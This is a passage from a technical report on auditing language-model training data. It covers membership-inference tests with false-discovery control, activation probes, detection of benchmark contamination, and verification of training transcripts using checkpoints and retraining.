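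4. Multiply every p-value by $1-\hat\pi$ and sort the results from smallest to largest.
5. Choose a target rate of false identifications, α. Find the largest rank $k$ whose scaled p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and name every candidate up to that rank. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control errors across many tests.

Suppose a publisher has 199 unseen articles and ten candidates. If five of the unseen articles score at least as low as one candidate, its p-value is (1 + 5)/200 = 0.03. With an estimated member share of 40% and a 10% target, the six smallest p-values might look like this:

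| Rank | p-value | Multiplied by 0.6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.120 | 0.06 |

If the other four are also above their limits, the method selects five articles, compared with four without the scaling. This example uses ten candidates to show the arithmetic, but the proof applies as the number of candidates becomes very large.

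The guarantee also assumes that the unseen texts come from the same distribution as the candidates that aren't members. Liu and colleagues suggest using text written after the model's training cutoff, which can reintroduce the fault in WikiMIA. If newer articles score as less familiar because of their subject matter, older candidates will get p-values that are too small, and the list may contain more false entries than the target allows.

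A 10% target applies to the average share of wrong entries over repeated uses, with an empty list counted as having no errors. A particular list can therefore be less than 90% correct. If none of a publisher's articles were in the training data, the method could still list some of them up to 10% of the time, and every entry on those lists would be wrong. A court would need to understand that the rate isn't the chance that a listed work is wrong.

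The method also finds few members at strict targets. In tests of three models and three scores on WikiMIA, it identified 0.5% to 5.9% of members at a 10% target and 10% to 53% at a 30% target. These figures may be too high, because WikiMIA's members are older than its non-members. Banaei and colleagues left out the scaling and applied the procedure to their randomised documents with a 5% target. Using their basic score, it identified no members, even when half the candidates were members. Using a score that also accounted for each document's noise, it identified an average of 54 out of 4,832.

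### Do activations reveal membership?

PTDI accepts any score, so a better score computed from activations would produce longer lists with the same guarantee. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to separate members from non-members at each layer of Qwen2-7B. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a newer version of WikiMIA. On the same model and dataset, *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.457 for a test based on the model's loss and 0.606 for its own method, which trains the model to reproduce each candidate and measures how well it succeeds.

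The probe's strong result may reflect the articles' dates rather than whether the model trained on them, because the dataset still separates members from non-members by date. Dai and colleagues checked for this with a classifier based on word frequencies and surface statistics, and the probe substantially outperformed it. That check is necessary but may be too weak, because activations also represent meaning and could reveal an article's date in ways that word counts miss. A better control would train the same probe on activations from a different model that had seen neither group. If it did equally well, the signal would have to come from the text.

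The probes reached only 0.553 and 0.605 on two sets of post-training data for Tulu 3. Probes also have to be trained on examples known to be in the training data, which a publisher suing the developer of a closed model is unlikely to have. *LUMIA* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2024) reports an average AUROC gain of 15.71% for probes, but this and other earlier results need the same controls. For now, activations add little evidence that a claimant could rely on.

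### Showing that a benchmark was left out

Showing that a benchmark was absent from the training data is harder, because a test that finds nothing may be too weak. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately contaminating Qwen2-7B with 64 questions from the maths benchmark MATH-500 and holding back another 64.

| Training on the 64 questions | AUROC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
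| Fine-tuning on solutions, once | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning on solutions, twice | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct final answers and never used the written solutions. It changed the probability of those solutions almost equally for the contaminated questions and the others, so the loss test did not detect the contamination. But accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the contaminated questions and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The gap grew from 0.9 to 8.2 points, although with so few questions the true gap could be from about 1 to 16 points.

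Activations didn't reveal this contamination either, at least by Dai and colleagues' measure. The amount of the written solution that a probe could recover changed almost equally in both groups. *LaRA* (2026) instead measures how activations across layers respond to perturbations, and reports that this can detect contamination from reinforcement learning. It also gives examples of a false alarm and a training example it missed, so a negative result wouldn't prove that a benchmark was absent from the training data.

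Even when researchers deliberately contaminate a model, the members and non-members can come from different dates. Yin and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.859 after fine-tuning a model on questions from AIME, a maths competition. The questions used for fine-tuning (members) came from 2021 to 2024 and the non-members from 2025, so the two groups could differ in other ways besides membership.

The best way to check for contamination is to search all the training data, including the reinforcement learning prompts, for exact copies and paraphrases of the benchmark questions. When the data isn't available, the most useful preparation is for the benchmark's creator to publish a random half of the questions and keep the rest secret. A model that does much better on the published half was probably trained on it. Someone with the model's weights can also deliberately train a copy on the questions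 to see whether the chosen test detects the contamination.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends recording what kind of contamination the auditor looked for, what access they had, how they calibrated the detector and how often it raises false alarms. The record also needs a date and a model version, since a later version may be trained on a web crawl that includes the benchmark.

### Verifying a training record

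*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains why it is unworkable for a regulator to check that a model was trained on a particular dataset by repeating the whole training run. This would take as much computation as the original run, and developers don't want to hand over their data and weights.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less compute. The developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints saved during the run.

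1. **Fix the starting point.** Before training, the developer computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of every data item. It hashes these together with a random number to get a seed, which determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same checkpoints.
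2. **Look for fresh memorisation.** A model's loss on a piece of data drops most sharply in the checkpoint just after it trains on that piece. For data item $d$ and weights $W_i$ at checkpoint $i$, the verifier calculates

$$M(d,W_i) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

and checks that $M$ jumps at the checkpoint where the transcript places $d$.

3. **Look for odd jumps in the weights.** An unusually large change between two checkpoints may mean that the developer joined two runs together or added undeclared data.
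4. **Retrain some segments.** The verifier repeats the training between selected checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the declared ones, allowing for small hardware differences.

Testing 1% of the data in steps 1 and 2 takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining. On a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, these checks detected joined runs, invented checkpoints and claims to have used data that the developer had left out.

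The main weakness is undeclared data, which the memorisation check can't detect because the verifier doesn't know what to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% GitHub code to one of the 18 segments, the weights changed by a suspicious amount and retraining confirmed the problem. A smaller addition in a few segments could escape notice. A verifier that had to choose three segments at random would have a one-in-six chance of including the altered one.

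A verified transcript can therefore show that a model was trained on substantially the declared data, but not that it was trained on exactly that dataset. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted triggers that need only a few examples. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training and is now a major part of building models.

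Outsiders have since used open models to try part of this at a larger scale. Banaei and colleagues reconstructed the data order for OLMo's final pretraining stage, checked unchanged samples against it, and repeated all 23,852 training steps with their own documents inserted. They showed that an outside team can rerun a substantial stage of training when the developer publishes the data, order and checkpoints, although they were not trying to verify the released model. A regulator would need similar material from the developer of a closed model, probably on a secure cluster that both sides trust.

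For a regulatory audit, a checked transcript is much stronger evidence than a membership score. Checking it requires access to the weights, but the tests use losses and weight changes, so reading activations adds nothing. The procedure can miss small additions to the data, though the verifier can partly make up for this by testing specific texts. If the developer says that a benchmark was absent, the verifier can search the declared data for the benchmark's questions and then score them at every checkpoint. A sudden jump in score relative to similar unpublished questions would identify a segment to retrain. Checking only the finished model could miss documents added early, because their effect fades. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, such documents kept at most about 21% of their peak effect by the end of the run.
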